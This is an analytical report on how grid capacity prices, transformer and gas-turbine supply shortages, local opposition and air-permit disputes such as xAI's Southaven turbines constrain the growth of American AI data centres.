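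*PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the new amount could be as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads. If so, more than 90% of the shortfall consisted of demand that utilities no longer expect by 2028. The forecasts probably fell partly because PJM has tightened its rules, much as Ohio did. A data centre now counts as "firm" demand only if its developer has made a financial commitment and has a service, construction or supply agreement.

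Even with the lower forecast, capacity would probably still have been scarce and the July auction no cheaper. Most of the shortage would have disappeared, but the remaining 630 MW would have left supply at about 99.6% of the requirement. At that level, the demand curve would have given a price of around $490, well above the cap. The requirement would have had to fall by roughly 8 GW before the price dropped below $325.

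In November, state consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor asked PJM to delay the December auction until it had corrected the forecast by taking data centres out (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and would threaten reliability.

### How much data centres have added to bills

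The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates the effect of data centres by comparing each auction's actual result with what it would have been without them. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) gives the monitor's latest estimates. Data centres caused $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the cost of the July 2026 auction, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions. These amounts include the effect of data centres not yet built.

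The monitor's estimate was higher for the 2025/26 auction, at about $9.3 billion, and has fallen since then largely because of the cap. In the 2027/28 auction, data centres raised the total cost by 65.5%, but without the cap they would have raised it by 283%. In the 2026/27 auction, including data centres added 82.1% to the cost but only 0.7% to the capacity that PJM bought. Other customers paid far more for almost the same supply, and most of the increase went to the owners of existing plants.

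Other critics put more of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) spent six months reconstructing the model that PJM uses to set its reserve. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, they conclude that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own energy model, so they have a commercial reason to find fault with PJM's. But the market monitor has also criticised PJM's model, arguing that plant failures in the storms of 2014 and 2022 may no longer be a good guide to future failures because PJM now prepares differently for cold weather. PJM replies that there is too little evidence that the problem is solved.

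These explanations are compatible. The curve is so steep that removing a few gigawatts of data centres would lower the price a great deal, and so would counting a few gigawatts of supply that PJM had missed. Either change alone could account for billions of dollars. The monitor's $29.4 billion and SemiAnalysis's $12 billion therefore overlap, so they can't be added together.

Capacity is only part of the cost of electricity. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up from $43.5 billion in 2024, according to the monitor's figures reported by Utility Dive. Capacity made up about 16% of the 2025 total and roughly a third of the increase. More than half of the increase came from the electricity itself, whose price depends heavily on the price of natural gas. The monitor says data centres have raised those costs too, but the auction comparison does not measure that effect.

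A home that draws 3 kilowatts at the busiest hour would have paid less than $3 a month for capacity at the 2024/25 price, and would pay about $30 a month at the latest price. The effect on actual bills varies, because many utilities own plants or have long contracts that protect their customers from the auction price. New Jersey's customers have little such protection, and their average bills rose by 17–20% in 2025.

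Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growing load in the United States has gone with lower average electricity prices, which seems to contradict the evidence above. Much of a bill pays for lines and other equipment whose cost hardly depends on how much electricity they carry. A new customer such as a data centre shares those costs and lowers everyone else's bills if the grid has spare capacity, but can raise them if the grid is full, because it makes the utility build more or bids up the price paid to existing plants. The laboratory's result is a good guide to grids with spare capacity, but PJM's grid is now full.

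A Cornell University study in *Nature Energy* in November 2026 found that data centres had paid $3.12 billion of $8.25 billion in related infrastructure costs, or 38%, leaving $5.13 billion for others to pay. These costs are separate from the auction's and easier for a state to address. A tariff like Ohio's can make a data centre pay for the lines built to serve it, but it cannot stop the data centre from raising the capacity price for every other customer in the region.

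### From bills to ballots

Politicians reacted to the prices well before the elections of November 2026. New Jersey's legislature ordered an investigation of PJM's market in August 2025, and governors across the region formed a group to press their interests that September. In January 2026, all 13 governors and the White House's National Energy Dominance Council jointly asked PJM to make data centres pay for new supply unless they bring their own or agree to have their power cut when supply is short. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House on 4 March to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centres.

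Joseph Bowring, who heads the market monitor, says the companies cannot keep that pledge under PJM's present rules. A company can pay for its own power lines, but as long as it buys capacity in the same auction as other customers, its demand raises the price for everyone. He proposes that data centres arrange their own generation, and that PJM hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. Households would then not pay for capacity to serve forecast data centres that were never built. This seems the most direct solution, although separating the auctions would not add turbines or power plants.

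PJM proposed a milder version, in which large new customers could connect before there was enough supply for them, but those without matching new generation would lose power first in an emergency. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). That leaves much of the decision to the states, which already control where data centres and power plants can go and what retail customers pay.

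Some states have begun to use that authority. New Jersey passed a law in 2026 under which its regulator expects to make data centres bear more of the costs and risks of serving them. Delaware has a law on data centres bringing their own power. Other states have considered taxes, restrictions and moratoria. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July that growing opposition had already led to some major projects being cancelled.

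Voters sided against data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. A measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents have organised, so this does not show that 98% of places would refuse a data centre. It does suggest that a developer has very little chance of winning a vote once opponents have organised. It is uncertain how much of the result was due to electricity prices, since people also object to data centres over noise, water and land, but bills give people who live nowhere near a site a reason to oppose it.

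The capacity price is small compared with AI companies' other costs. At the current cap, capacity for a 1 GW data centre costs about $119 million a year, while the Abilene site will cost more than $33 billion per gigawatt to build. Removing the cap would add about $84 million a year, far less than a company would lose by leaving the chips idle. An auction is supposed to ration a scarce good by making some buyers drop out, but in PJM the buyers with the most new demand are the least likely to do so. The households that mind the price most can't easily use much less electricity at the busiest hour, but they can vote against new data centres.

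### Whether refusals reduce the total

A refused project may move to another county or state, start later, or never happen. The first two outcomes seem much more common so far. Ohio's pause, for example, probably did not slow AI much, because developers could build elsewhere. A local vote cannot affect data centres that already have permits and contracts, and these are most of the ones that will open in the next year or two.

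A delay has little effect while growth is this fast. If capacity doubles every year, half of the capacity at the end of any year is new. If refusals delayed a tenth of all new projects by a year, total capacity would be 5% lower than otherwise, or less than a month behind. If companies never built that tenth anywhere and did not replace it, total capacity would eventually be 10% lower, or about eight weeks behind. Refusals would have to stop half of all new projects to set AI back by a year.

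This arithmetic assumes that refusals are scattered and that the remaining projects go ahead as planned, and both assumptions could be wrong. Only a limited number of places have spare grid capacity, willing landowners and good network connections. Developers tend to choose the best ones first, so each refusal pushes them towards sites that take longer to connect. Refusals may also spread, because politicians elsewhere can see how the votes went. A state moratorium removes many sites at once, and several neighbouring states acting together could close most of a regional grid to new projects. Morningstar DBRS warned that growing opposition could weaken the credit quality of data centre projects, which might raise the cost of building even in places that welcome them.

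The utilities in PJM had lowered their forecasts before the November votes, so stricter rules for counting projects are a more likely cause than opposition to data centres. For now, refusals probably delay the AI industry's growth by weeks or months, not years. That would change if large states with many planned sites, such as Virginia, Ohio or Texas, stopped approving data centres at about the same time.

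Many states may prefer to accept data centres that bring their own power. That would protect other customers from much of the increase in capacity prices and give developers a way to answer local opposition. But a new data centre would then have to wait for a new power plant, and manufacturers of the turbines and transformers that the plant needs already have long order books.

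## Transformers: equipment that takes years to deliver

Every data centre or power plant that joins a grid needs transformers, and large ones typically take two to four years to arrive. A developer that orders one when it buys its land will probably finish the building before the transformer arrives.

### What the equipment does

A transformer consists of two coils of wire around a shared steel core. Alternating current in the first coil magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the second coil. The ratio of the voltages equals the ratio of turns in the coils. If the first coil has 1,000 turns and receives 345,000 volts, a second coil with 100 turns delivers 34,500. The heat lost in a power line rises with the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage, and therefore a tenth of the current, cuts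 the loss in that line by 99%.

The core is a stack of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that the steel magnetises easily in one direction and wastes little energy. The coils are usually copper wrapped in paper insulation and sit in a tank of oil that insulates and cools them. Insulated connectors called bushings carry the current through the wall of the tank.

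The National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by executives who advise the US president, defines large power transformers as those that operate above 34,500 volts. They are installed at substations and at power plants, where they are called generator step-up units. The biggest weigh about 400 tons. A 1 GW campus would need at least seven units of 160 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equal to megawatts here), plus spares. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a US Department of Energy presentation, reports that manufacturers make an average of only 1.3 large transformers from each design. Utilities run their grids at different voltages and write their own specifications, so factories cannot mass-produce the units or easily automate the work.

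Inside the campus, smaller transformers in metal cabinets lower the voltage again for each building. The site also needs switchgear, which connects and isolates circuits, and circuit breakers, which cut the current when something fails. The chips cannot run if any of this equipment is missing.

### How long the wait is

Before the shortage, a large transformer took roughly a year to arrive. Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* gives a range of 5 to 16 months in 2010, based on trade-case data that the Department of Energy published. Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, gives 7 to 14 months before the pandemic. Kennedy and others put the earlier wait at 24 to 30 months, which looks much too high for a typical unit and makes the change since then seem smaller than it was.

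Current figures run from one year to five, mostly because they measure different things:

- **About two and a half years** is an average. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025, as reported in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, found 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) groups units by type and not by voltage, so the averages combine modest substation units with the very largest.
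- **Four years** is the top of the usual range. Industry leaders told the IEA that large units take "up to four years", twice as long as in 2021, according to the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*.
- **Five years** is an extreme. One American factory quoted it to the National Infrastructure Advisory Council in 2024.
- **12 to 14 months** is a broker's offer. Patrick Tarver, who sells transformers from several manufacturers, told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation unit in that time. But he starts counting only once the buyer has approved the engineering drawings.

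The best estimate of the wait for a transformer is the average for an ordinary project and four years for one that needs an unusually large unit. Waits had stabilised somewhat by June 2026, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026). Switchgear delivery is quicker, and took an average of 44 weeks in mid-2025.

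Power transformers cost 77% more in 2025 than in 2019, according to Wood Mackenzie. The IEA found a similar rise after adjusting for inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* gives a smaller real increase for the United States, roughly 40% from 2020 to 2024. These increases hardly deter AI companies because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, all the electrical equipment in a data centre makes up less than 10% of its cost.

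### Why the factories fell behind

According to Wood Mackenzie, American demand for power transformers rose 119% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for generator step-up units rose 274%. Data centres are only one cause. Solar farms need a lot of transformer capacity for the energy they produce, because their transformers have to handle the midday peak. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council calculates that 5,000 MW of solar panels produce as much energy in a year as a 1,000 MW conventional plant, so they need about five times the transformer capacity. Utilities also have to replace old equipment. A 2020 government study found that the average large transformer in service was 38 years old, near or past the end of its design life.

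Manufacturers were slow to respond because several had expanded during the housing bubble of 2004–2007 and lost money when demand collapsed in 2008. Those that want to expand now have trouble finding workers, partly because some factories are in rural areas and the work requires long training. The United States makes only about 20% of the large power transformers it uses and has few domestic sources of the special steel they require. Tariffs on steel and copper raise costs for both importers and American factories.

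A single part can also delay a transformer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for the bushings of one German manufacturer's tap changers, the devices that adjust a transformer's voltage while it runs.

Materials do not seem to be the main limit, though. Wood Mackenzie reported that the price of electrical steel had fallen by 60–70%, and its *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that suppliers' profit margins on power transformers had quadrupled. If steel were the scarcest input, steelmakers would be collecting most of the extra profit. It went to transformer manufacturers instead, which suggests that the shortage is in factory space and skilled labour.

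Tarver says there is no shortage, and that utilities' approved-vendor lists keep out suppliers who could deliver sooner. He profits when buyers believe this, but he may be partly right. Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply fell 30% short of demand in 2025. A gap that size would add about 22 weeks to the queue every year, yet the average wait rose from 120 weeks in 2024 to 128 in mid-2025 and then roughly levelled off. Either the true gap is smaller, or many buyers found another source or gave up.

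Manufacturers have announced nearly $2 billion of new North American capacity since 2023, according to Power Magazine. Hitachi Energy has since added a plant in Mississippi, which Kowalski (2026) describes in *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*. The main new American factories are:

| Factory | Product | Cost | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | Large power transformers | $150 million | Early 2027 |
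| Eaton, South Carolina | Three-phase transformers, mostly for large users | $340 million | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | Large power transformers | $457 million | 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | Transformers of 10–160 MVA | $528 million | 2029 |

Extensions to existing plants will help sooner. HD Hyundai Electric, for example, planned to raise its American output by 30% by 2026. But supplies of grid equipment could still fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030, according to Johns Hopkins University research reported by Trapnell (2026) in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the gap, and a trade disruption would raise the transformer shortfall to 25%, as Tuddenham (2026) reports in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*.

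### Was half of 2026's capacity delayed?

Kennedy claims that nearly half of the 12 GW of American capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, which he and many others blame mainly on electrical equipment. This claim began as a forecast about the whole world. In *Data center outlook*, a February 2026 report for the data firm Sightline Climate, Wang (2026) counted at least 16 GW of large projects due to open worldwide that year, of which about 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW had only been announced. Because 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was delayed, Wang wrote that it "wouldn't be surprising" if 30–50% of the 2026 capacity was late.

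On 1 April, a Bloomberg article about dependence on Chinese electrical parts used Sightline's American figures of 12 GW planned, with about a third of it under construction. The next day, Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026) repeated that nearly half of the projects were "expected to be delayed or canceled". Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that half of them already "have been" delayed or canceled. Sightline had counted only nine cancellations in all, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*.

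The forecast also does not fit its own evidence well. Sightline puts construction at 12 to 18 months, so a project that had not broken ground by February could not open that year. On that basis, 11 of the 16 GW, or 69%, would have been late. Sightline's forecast range was lower than that, which suggests its analysts expected some of those projects to be further along than their database showed.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think Sightline's database missed a lot. They found from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. In six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for sites the largest companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they rent. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, but its objection is probably right, because AI's worldwide power capacity seems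 to have grown by roughly 20 GW in 2026, more than Sightline's entire list for the year.

Nobody has published how much of the delay came from electrical equipment. Sightline named power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition without dividing the total among them. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe three late projects in detail, and a wait for transformers was not the main cause of any of them:

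- In New Jersey, the builder of a site for the cloud company Nebius planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months. Late deliveries added two months, and slow installation of the cooling and electrical systems stretched the total to 10 or 11.
- In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific had trouble with permits, weather and a redesign for new chips. SemiAnalysis suspects that an exploding transformer also contributed.
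- In New Mexico, an Oracle campus has slipped to 2029, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, for lack of a gas pipeline.

Three chosen cases are too few to show what percentage of projects are late, but they show that projects can be late for reasons that faster transformer deliveries would not fix. The 12 GW claim is therefore weak evidence that half of American data centres are late, and weaker evidence that transformers are the cause. Goldman Sachs's similar prediction does not settle the question either, because "planned" capacity can include projects that have only been announced. Among sites that experienced companies are already building, the late share is probably well below half.

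### How large buyers get round the queue

The big AI companies have mostly avoided the wait by ordering early. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, they now reserve transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a project. Several major manufacturers have full order books for three to four years on their main product lines, and buyers pay in advance to hold a place. A company with many sites can do this at little risk because it can send the equipment to another project if one fails, which works best if its sites share a standard design. Standardisation would also help the factories, and one large manufacturer told the National Infrastructure Advisory Council that it could raise output at existing plants by a significant factor. Used transformers are a less dependable way to avoid the wait, since a unit built for one substation often does not suit another.

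Some companies buy transformers from China. American imports of high-power Chinese transformers rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Knuhtsen and colleagues believe that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese manufacturer Sieyuan. Developers also order prefabricated electrical rooms, which reduce the need for skilled labour on site.

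Reserving a place does not increase the number of transformers, so other buyers wait longer. Smaller and newer data centre developers have had the most delays, according to Latitude Media. American utilities are also at a disadvantage because most do not buy transformers under long-term contracts, and state regulators may object to utilities tying up money in stock. Some European utilities, by contrast, have reserved factory capacity for five to ten years. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Newsweek that utilities have to outbid data centre developers who can pay extra for speed, and that households will face higher bills and less reliable power as a result. Home builders reported delays caused by transformer shortages as early as 2023.

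### What the ceiling means for AI forecasts

A large transformer ordered in December 2026 will arrive in about May 2029 if it takes the average time. Expanding production takes two to three years, so new factories would not help much sooner. The number of large transformers available in 2027 and 2028 is therefore already close to fixed. If AI systems became much more capable in 2027 and their owners wanted far more data centres at once, they would have to use equipment they had already ordered or take it from other buyers. Better software could speed up design work and help utilities carry more power on existing lines, but workers would still have to wind the transformers' coils, and new workers would have to be trained.

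Outbidding other buyers for equipment could support rapid growth for a while. Suppose data centres receive a fifth of all large transformers and total output stays the same. They could double their purchases twice, which would leave everyone else with a fifth of the supply instead of four-fifths, but a third doubling would be impossible. AI's power capacity has been doubling roughly every year, and so have its yearly additions. At that rate, data centres would need the entire supply in a little over two years. They would probably have problems sooner, because the buyers they outbid would include the power plants they depend on.

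A company can avoid part of this queue by generating electricity at the data centre, which reduces its need for high-voltage grid equipment. But the gas turbines most of these companies want also have a long backlog.

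## Memphis: gas turbines and the price of avoiding the grid

When xAI opened its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. According to Works in Progress, the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines instead of waiting for a larger connection. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. Connecting to an American grid takes 36 to 84 months, according to Rabobank's analysis *The sprint*.

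Engineers call this on-site, or behind-the-meter, generation. If every AI company could do what xAI did, slow grids would hardly limit AI. Many companies are trying, but it is now harder to find turbines to rent and to start them without waiting for air permits, as xAI did.

### How xAI got its turbines

xAI rented generators for its first site, Colossus 1, as Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel explain in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (2025). It got 16 MW turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure and 34 truck-mounted gas engine systems from VoltaGrid. Ordinary trucks can carry these machines, and a crew can have them running within weeks. Renting also let xAI skip the manufacturers' order queues. Its plan was to switch to grid power once the utility had upgraded the transmission lines, and then to keep the generators for emergencies.

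xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2, which is also in Memphis, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi approved the plans first. Pandey and colleagues think xAI chose the border on purpose, so that both states could consider its plans and it could build in whichever approved them sooner.

The best record of what xAI built there is the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which began the civil rights organisation's federal lawsuit. An xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the land in July 2025. The site had three turbines on 1 August, 18 by the end of October, and 27 by early January 2026. The complaint lists them by model and puts their combined capacity at 495 MW or more.

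That is about 40% of the 1,246 MW of IT power that Epoch AI now attributes to Colossus 2, so the site must also use grid power or newer generators. xAI has permission to replace the 27 turbines with 41 permanent ones, which would produce about 1,200 MW, according to the NAACP's comments on the draft permit. These would not quite power the computing equipment at full load, let alone the cooling.

### The air permits

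The federal Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before building a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year, and to install the best available pollution controls. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. xAI had no permit for them. It had asked Mississippi's environmental regulator on 25 July 2025 whether it needed one. Four days later, Whitlock (2025) replied for the regulator in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* that the turbines were exempt as long as each stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. He also urged xAI to keep emissions low because of the area's existing air quality.

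The NAACP argues that a turbine on a trailer, unlike a truck, is not a mobile source because it does not move while it runs. Federal turbine standards support this reading, since they count a turbine as stationary even if it is mounted on a vehicle to make it portable. Mississippi's list of exemptions does not include temporary use. The NAACP also says in its complaint that xAI laid concrete pads and installed at least ten transformers, which suggests that the company meant to stay. The 14 smaller turbines have catalytic equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, but the 13 larger ones rely on water injection.

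Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved the 41 permanent turbines on 10 March 2026, three weeks after a public hearing at which every speaker opposed them, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. The permit requires pollution controls, and xAI and the regulator say the plant will meet air quality standards. The state seems to have hurried. Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit, Southaven community left with dread* quotes a December email in which a state official told the Environmental Protection Agency that his managers wanted the draft permit ready for public notice by mid-January.

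Three disputes remain open:

- The NAACP and two other groups appealed against the new permit in April 2026.
- The NAACP's lawsuit over the 27 original turbines is going ahead. The Justice Department tried to end it, but the district court refused on 19 October. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that it has the power to end the suit, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the regulator's letter does not bind the court, as Stan reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026).
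- Residents filed a proposed class action in June over the plant's noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. In July xAI and SpaceX, its owner since early 2026, asked the court to throw out several of the claims.

The October ruling lets the case proceed but does not order xAI to switch anything off. The regulator's 12-month exemption is running out anyway. It ended on 1 August 2026 for any of the first three turbines still on site, and will end by early January 2027 for the last of the 27.

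### What the neighbours breathe

The only effect on air quality measured so far is near Colossus 1. Ostrovsky reports that University of Tennessee researchers, in a 2025 analysis for TIME magazine, found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in nearby Memphis neighbourhoods after xAI installed the turbines. Nitrogen dioxide can aggravate asthma and other respiratory diseases. The timing is good evidence that the turbines caused the spike, but we can't tell from it how many people became ill.

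The figures for Southaven are estimates by xAI's opponents of what the plant could emit at full output. *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), from Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP, puts nitrogen oxides at more than 5,000 tons a year, three times the figure in the April complaint. Earthjustice's estimates for formaldehyde and fine particles have also more than doubled since April, so the plant has probably grown.

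An independent study that the NAACP cites estimated that particle pollution from the permanent turbines would cause $30–44 million of health damage a year, or about $3–4 per megawatt-hour (MWh) if the turbines ran constantly. The estimate leaves out noise and ozone, so the full harm is larger. But xAI could pay several times that amount without changing its decision, so permits matter more to the neighbours than any pollution charge would.

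Fines would not deter a company in xAI's position either. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, xAI would owe up to $3.4 million a day. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, so 495 MW could bring in about $15 million a day. The NAACP has also asked the court to shut the turbines down until they have permits, which is a greater risk for xAI.

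### Electricity as a share of AI's costs

xAI was willing to go to this trouble because electricity is cheap in comparison with the chips that use it. This is also the main reason why Epoch AI's researchers, who set out their case in December 2025, worry less than others about power.

Electricity is cheap compared with the data center it powers. At $60 per MWh, a typical price in such arguments, running 1 GW for a year costs about $530 million. The Abilene site will cost more than $33 billion per gigawatt to build, or $6.7 billion a year if the owner spreads that over five years, roughly the useful life of the chips. Electricity is then 7% of the yearly total, and doubling its price would raise that total by another 7%.

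The figure of $60 per MWh is too low for a new data centre today. Rabobank puts grid alternatives at $90–95 per MWh and on-site power at $100–165. The table repeats the calculation at those prices, keeping the cost of the site itself at $6.7 billion a year.

| Power source | Price per MWh | Electricity per GW, per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | $60 | $0.53 billion | 7% |
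| Grid | $92.50 | $0.81 billion | 11% |
| Cheapest on-site power | $100 | $0.88 billion | 12% |
| Most expensive on-site power | $165 | $1.45 billion | 18% |

Rabobank estimates that power makes up 10–15% of a data centre's total cost, which roughly agrees with this calculation. Moving from the grid to the most expensive on-site power would raise the total yearly cost by less than 9%. These figures depend somewhat on the assumption that equipment lasts five years. If it lasted eight, doubling the original $60 price would add 11% instead of 7%. On the other hand, data centres draw less than their full capacity on average, which lowers the grid bill, and the calculation leaves out staff and interest.

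Opening a site sooner is worth far more than the money saved by waiting for grid power. By Pandey and colleagues' revenue estimate, opening a 1 GW site six months earlier brings in an extra $5–6 billion, enough to cover the extra cost of even the most expensive on-site power for about eight years. If the true revenue were half as large, it would cover about four years.

Epoch AI is therefore right that the price of power will not stop AI companies. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, nevertheless calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because CSIS is mainly concerned with "speed-to-power", its term for how soon a data centre can get electricity. A company can pay twice the usual price and still have to wait if manufacturers have already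 sold the turbines it wants.

### The queue for turbines

The table below shows how long buyers wait. The first three rows come from Pandey and colleagues in December 2025, when waits for all three types were still growing. In the last row, the delivery time comes from Rabobank, and the cost comes from New Jersey's utility regulator, which reported it for an efficient gas plant.

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Time to deliver |
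|---|---|---|
| Small industrial gas turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |
| Large gas turbines | About $3,000 | 3–7 years |

The large turbines are the most efficient. Power companies usually combine them with a steam turbine that runs on their exhaust heat. The combined plant turns more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, but it takes about two years to build after the turbine arrives. AI companies mostly choose smaller machines, which waste more gas but start producing power sooner.

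Manufacturers cannot quickly make more turbines of any size. The hardest parts to get are the blades and cores, which have to withstand very high temperatures and speeds. Each blade is grown as a single crystal from a special nickel alloy. Some of the alloy ingredients are scarce, and China controls exports of one of them, yttrium. The cores need high-temperature ceramics, which are also in short supply.

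According to Epoch AI, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest site will have about five times as much capacity in two years, when a turbine ordered today would start up. Companies therefore have to order equipment for data centres they have barely planned.

xAI's method also works less well the more companies use it. A rental fleet contains only so many turbines, and a company that arrives after the others have rented them all has to order from a factory. xAI itself has now joined the queue, with an order for 1.9 GW of large turbines from the Korean manufacturer Doosan. Meta's on-site plant in Ohio combines five types of turbine and engine, which Pandey and colleagues take as a sign that its builders used whatever they could get in time.

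On-site plants need spare generators too. The American grid delivers power 99.93% of the time, or all but about six hours a year. To match that reliability, a 1 GW data centre needs well over 1 GW of generators, because some will always be broken or under maintenance.

Air permits can take a year or more, even in states that approve plants quickly. A company waiting for new turbines loses less time because it can apply in the meantime, but one that has rented turbines and could start next month would have to wait for the permit. Judge Brown's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but it makes the trailer exemption a riskier way to avoid that wait.

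### Gas and pipelines

A gigawatt of small turbines that convert 38% of their fuel into electricity burns about 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day. American wells produce roughly 110 billion cubic feet a day, so a few gigawatts make little difference nationally. Developers have proposed more than 100 GW of on-site gas plants. If they built them all, the plants would burn 13% to 20% of the country's gas output, depending on their efficiency. Spyker's *Gas-Fired Intelligence, Part 2* points out that they would also compete for gas with new export terminals.

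For now, getting a pipeline to the site is a more common problem than the national gas supply. The Oracle campus in New Mexico that SemiAnalysis expects to slip to 2029 lacks a pipeline rather than turbines. A new pipeline, like a new power line, has to cross other people's land, so a developer who avoids the grid may face a similar delay. This is one reason to build in Texas. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints* reports that many leading developers are planning on-site plants of 5 GW or more there. It says on-site gas is easier to permit in Texas, and argues that utilities drive developers away by demanding large deposits while often facing no penalty for connecting them late.

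### How much on-site power is real

Developers have proposed over 130 GW of on-site power for American data centres, more than 80% of it from gas, according to Rabobank. The total is more than twice the capacity of all the world's AI data centres. McKinsey expects demand from all American data centres to grow by 120 GW by 2030, so developers will not build everything they have proposed.

Much less has been ordered. Pandey and colleagues found that by the end of 2025, 12 suppliers had each secured over 400 MW of on-site gas orders for American data centres, so the total was at least 4.8 GW. The largest order was for a 2.3 GW plant in Texas for OpenAI and Oracle. Even less was running, as xAI had deployed just over 500 MW near its data centres and every other major AI cluster ran on grid power.

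The on-site capacity in operation must have grown in 2026, but it is probably still only a few gigawatts, because most turbines ordered in 2025 will not arrive until 2027 or 2028. American AI capacity is now about 25 GW and would need to grow by another 25 GW in 2027 to keep doubling. Even if on-site orders doubled in 2026, to about 10 GW, they would cover less than half of that growth. On-site generation therefore helps the companies that ordered early a great deal, but the industry as a whole still depends on the grid.

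The insurance broker Howden calculated that if data centres kept growing at their current rate without taking a larger share of grid capacity, they would need to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 GW, off the grid by 2030. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports that Howden considers this unlikely.

Some of the proposals are very speculative. Fermi, a company that plans a huge gas-powered campus in Texas, went public in October 2025 at a $16 billion valuation with no announced customers or revenue, according to Latitude Media's *The great electron race*. Its shares fell 34% in one day that December, after a prospective tenant withdrew from a $150 million deal to help pay for construction.

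### Other ways to make power on site

Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, are the quickest alternative. Rabobank estimates they can be delivered in 90 days. But Bloom Energy is still the main supplier, so the wait would probably be longer if many companies ordered gigawatts at once.

Piston engines take 15 to 24 months, and their makers need fewer exotic alloys than turbine makers do. But their small size is a problem at large sites. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 2 GW plant would need 500 engines of 5 MW each and more than 2,000 engine services a year.

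Solar panels with batteries could be ready before a large gas plant because they need no turbine, pipeline or air permit. However, supplying a constant 1 GW in a sunny place, where panels average 20% of their maximum output, requires about 5 GW of panels covering roughly 100 square kilometres, plus enough batteries to last the night. Today's batteries typically run down after a few hours, so the site would also need gas or grid power for cloudy weeks. Solar will probably reduce fuel use at many sites before any site can replace its turbines with it.

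New nuclear reactors will arrive too late to help much this decade. Pandey and colleagues do not expect small reactors to add significant power before about 2029. Google is exploring data centres in orbit, which would get nearly constant sunlight and need no grid connection, but these are unlikely to add gigawatts of capacity before 2030.

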